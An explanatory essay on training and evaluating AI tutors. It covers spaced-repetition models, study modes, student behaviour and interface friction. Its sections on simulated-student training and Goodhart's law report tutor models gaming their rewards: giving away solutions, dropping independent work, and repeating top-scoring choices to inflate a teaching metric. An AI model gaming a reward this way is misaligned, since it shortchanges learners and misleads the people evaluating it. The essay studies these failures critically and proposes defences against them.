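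Settles and Meeder tested the method on records of 12.9 million word-practice sessions. Its predictions of recall were off by 0.128 on average, compared with 0.235 for the Leitner system and 0.175 for assuming the average recall rate every time. But it was poor at ranking words by likelihood of recall. Given one word that a learner had recalled and one she had not, it assigned the recalled word a higher probability only 54% of the time, about the same as the Leitner system.

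Duolingo then judged the method by engagement. In a six-week test with almost a million students, switching from the Leitner system to half-life regression reduced the rate at which students returned to practise again the next day by 7.3%. In a second test, with 3.3 million students, Duolingo removed the information about individual words from the model, and next-day returns for any activity rose by 12%. The two versions of the model had predicted recall about equally well on past data, so the rise in returns isn't evidence that students remembered more. Neither test compared how many words students remembered.

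Duolingo's streaks, which count consecutive days of study, serve a different goal. If all of a learner's words have half-lives of several weeks, she has little need to practise tomorrow according to the memory model, but she risks losing her streak if she doesn't. The streak also grows by one day whether she practises her weakest words or repeats an easy lesson. It can still help her memory by spreading her practice over many days and encouraging her to keep using the app.

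Half-life regression suits vocabulary because each word has a short answer that software can mark. An explanation of why bond prices fall is harder to divide into questions with such answers.

### Tutors trained on simulated students

Researchers training conversational tutors have mostly replaced the learner with another language model. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) rewarded replies likely to make a simulated student's next answer correct. It used a simulation because the researchers could not get access to enough real students.

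Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, rewarded a tutor for success at the end of a whole conversation. Their simulated student tried a mathematics problem, talked to the tutor, and tried the same problem again. If other models judged that the tutor had given away the answer or taught badly, the researchers subtracted a penalty $\lambda$:

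$$\text{reward} = \text{student's success rate} - \lambda \times (\text{1 if the judges object, otherwise 0})$$

With no penalty, the tutor raised the student's success rate by 36.2 percentage points, but it revealed the solution in 89.5% of conversations, up from 29.3% before training. With a penalty of 1.5, it raised the success rate by 21.2 points and revealed the solution in 5.4% of conversations.

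A better test might make the penalty unnecessary. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) gave the simulated student a new version of the problem, with different numbers or a different story, and let it see only its own side of the conversation with the tutor. The reward was the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved. For example, a student who went from 20% to 40% correct produced a reward of (0.4 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.25.

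Even so, when the researchers trained a small tutor on this reward alone, it gave away the solution in 61% of conversations. Adding strict rules against making false statements or giving away solutions cut this to 31%, while the student's gain hardly changed (0.23 without the rules and 0.25 with them). The simulated student did about as well after copying a solution as after working one out, so the reward did not discourage giving solutions away. Human learners may well differ, as the classroom trials suggest, but a tutor trained this way practises only with simulated students.

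The training also made the tutor stop assigning independent work, whereas good tutors gradually reduce their help and ask students to work alone. Each training episode covered only one problem, and the benefit of independent work would have come later.

Macina and colleagues tested an earlier tutor from the same line of research in their own simulation, and it gave away the solution in 83% of conversations. Good behaviour in one simulation may therefore not carry over to another. The simulated students also have no memory between conversations, so researchers can't use them to train tutors to improve what students remember a week later. Neither project tested its tutors on real students.

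### What study modes change

Companies have taken a simpler approach by giving an existing chatbot different instructions. According to Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026), ChatGPT's developers accept that people can use the standard version as an "answer machine". Study mode uses the same model with instructions to offer hints, ask questions and check understanding. In *Introducing study mode*, OpenAI accepted that instructions alone would produce some inconsistent behaviour and said it planned to train its main models to teach this way later.

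Claude's Learning Mode also asks guiding questions and encourages reflection, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Study Mode for ChatGPT*. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) describes Gemini's Guided Learning as explaining a subject gradually, with short questions along the way. *TeachLM* (2025) tested all three modes by hand and found that they spent almost no time finding out what the student already knew. ChatGPT still seemed to give answers away with little prompting.

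Instructions can have large effects, however. Macina and colleagues ran simulated lessons in which Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.48 out of 1 for rigour with a plain prompt and 0.92 when the prompt included the marking criteria. Another language model did the marking, so the improvement shows that Claude could follow the criteria, not that students would learn more.

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports early results from a randomised trial of study mode with more than 300 college students. Some prepared for exams in sessions of about 40 minutes with one of two versions of study mode, and others used online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, without AI summaries. Students offered study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics. In neuroscience there was no distinguishable difference, and technical problems had cut into some students' study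 time.

As in the Sierra Leone trial of Gemini's Guided Learning, no group used an ordinary chatbot, so the results can't show whether study mode's hints and questions helped.

OpenAI is developing a set of measures that track learners over time, and is studying it with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18. Software identifies moments of learning in their conversations, grades them, and follows changes in things like persistence and recall. OpenAI intends to use the results to improve its models. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* is sceptical of a company inventing a new measure to show that its product works. This concern is fair for the automated grades, but the measures can also include schools' own exam results, which OpenAI doesn't mark.

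### Do learners accept the guidance?

A study mode can help only if students leave it on. The most detailed evidence of whether they do comes from university course assistants. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) describes one with several modes. Homework mode, which withheld direct answers, accounted for 54% of conversations, partly because the software switched it on when it detected a homework question. Students had to choose practice mode themselves, and they used it much less. The default setting may therefore matter more than whether a study mode exists.

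Kobler and colleagues compared four course tools, designed to guide students, with an unrestricted assistant used on another course. They classed 66.5% of conversations with the guided tools as answer-seeking, against 92% with the unrestricted assistant. The same biochemistry students used two of the guided tools, one after the other. The first gave answers when pressed, while the second kept asking guiding questions until students showed that they understood. Students' resistance to guidance, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.16 with the first tool and 0.33 with the second. However, they used the second tool later in the semester, when they were under more pressure.

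Students don't always resent the extra effort. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), people who practised with a questioning tutor spent 13.3 minutes on the session, compared with about 7 minutes for those who received answers or explanations. But they rated the experience as 0.38 standard deviations less burdensome than those who received explanations did, which was the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The difference was larger for people who knew less at the start.

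Getting students to stop asking only for answers is also easier than getting them to practise. In *Beyond Access* (2026), all the statistics students who received guidance on using a chatbot asked about the process rather than just the answer, compared with 22% of those who used it freely. But only 26% of the guided students practised active learning, compared with 11% of the others, and that difference was not statistically significant.

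Satisfaction surveys may not help a company choose between such designs. Kobler and colleagues applied their measures to 100 conversations from another project and found almost no correlation between students' satisfaction and how much the students were exploring a subject rather than seeking answers ($r = -0.02$). In *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (2025), university instructors tried a chatbot that asked questions and one that mainly explained. The chatbot they preferred matched the one they felt they had learned from only 39% of the time.

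### Friction outside tutoring

Designers can also add friction for people who aren't studying. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgment, such as asking users for their own answer before showing the AI's. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

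*To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports that interrupting people to make them think about a decision reduced their acceptance of an AI's wrong recommendations more than explaining the recommendations did. But people tended to trust and like an interface less when they performed better with it. A company that selected interfaces by user ratings could therefore reject the ones that led to better decisions. The interruptions also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who would rather avoid it, who might need them most.

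Social media companies have tried a similar interruption. In 2020 Twitter began asking people who were about to share an article they hadn't opened whether they wanted to read it first. The obvious measure of success is how many people then open the article, but that still counts clicks. The company would have to ask some of those users about the article later to find out whether the prompt improves understanding.

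### Is it paternalistic to withhold an answer?

Someone who asks what a bond is worth while filling in a tax form wants the number. A chatbot that responds with a guiding question wastes their time and treats them as a pupil without their consent. Most requests to a general assistant are arguably like this, so whether the chatbot teaches or just answers should depend on the user's purpose.

Even pupils who are there to learn can get too much guidance. The human tutors supervising LearnLM edited or rewrote about a quarter of its messages, and 44% of those changes adjusted the pace, usually because its questions were exasperating the pupil. One tutor described a pupil asking "Can I go now?" because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had found the right answer.

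But a user's immediate request doesn't always reflect their purpose. A student who asks for a solution may also want to pass next month's exam. An Anthropic education specialist told The Decoder that students often worry about shortcuts, and some even fear "brain rot". People in the screen-time experiment set limits that they could not override the same day. A student could similarly choose, at the start of a course, to receive hints before solutions. Because she had chosen this friction herself, it would be hard to call it paternalistic.

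Schools are a different case because they already require pupils to attempt some work alone, and a school that switches on a study mode for homework is making the same decision. Outside school, if it is unclear whether a user wants an answer or an explanation, an assistant can ask and then respect the reply.

### Can a learning metric be gamed?

A measure of good teaching is as open to Goodhart's law as any other. *The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, 2026) introduces a measure of how well a tutor adapts to a student. The tutor had to plan five activities and make five choices for each, such as how much guidance to give. The measure scored each choice against a description of the student and averaged the scores, on a scale from −1 to +1.

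The researchers then fine-tuned a model to improve on the cases where a leading AI tutor had scored worst. The average score for these cases rose from +0.05 to +0.42. But the plans' average rating from 31 trained educators, who did not know which plans came from the fine-tuned model, fell from 4.46 to 3.03.

The model had learned to repeat the highest-scoring choices in all five activities. Suppose that close guidance scores 0.8 for a beginner and light guidance scores 0.2. A plan with close guidance in three activities and light guidance in the last two averages 0.56, while one with close guidance throughout averages 0.8. The plan that reduces guidance is probably better teaching, because the student should need less help by the fourth activity. The measure didn't reflect this because it was calculated as if she remained a beginner throughout. When Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la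 Cruz took her progress into account, the fine-tuned model still scored higher, but by less.

Testing real students a week later, without help, would be harder to game, because a tutor can't raise the score by producing plausible lesson plans. The tutor could still teach only what the test covers, or discourage weaker students from taking it. A company can reduce these risks by having outsiders write new questions for each test and by reporting how many learners never took it. It should also keep a second test out of training. If scores rise on the test used for training but not on the second one, the tutor has learned to raise a score without improving what students understand.
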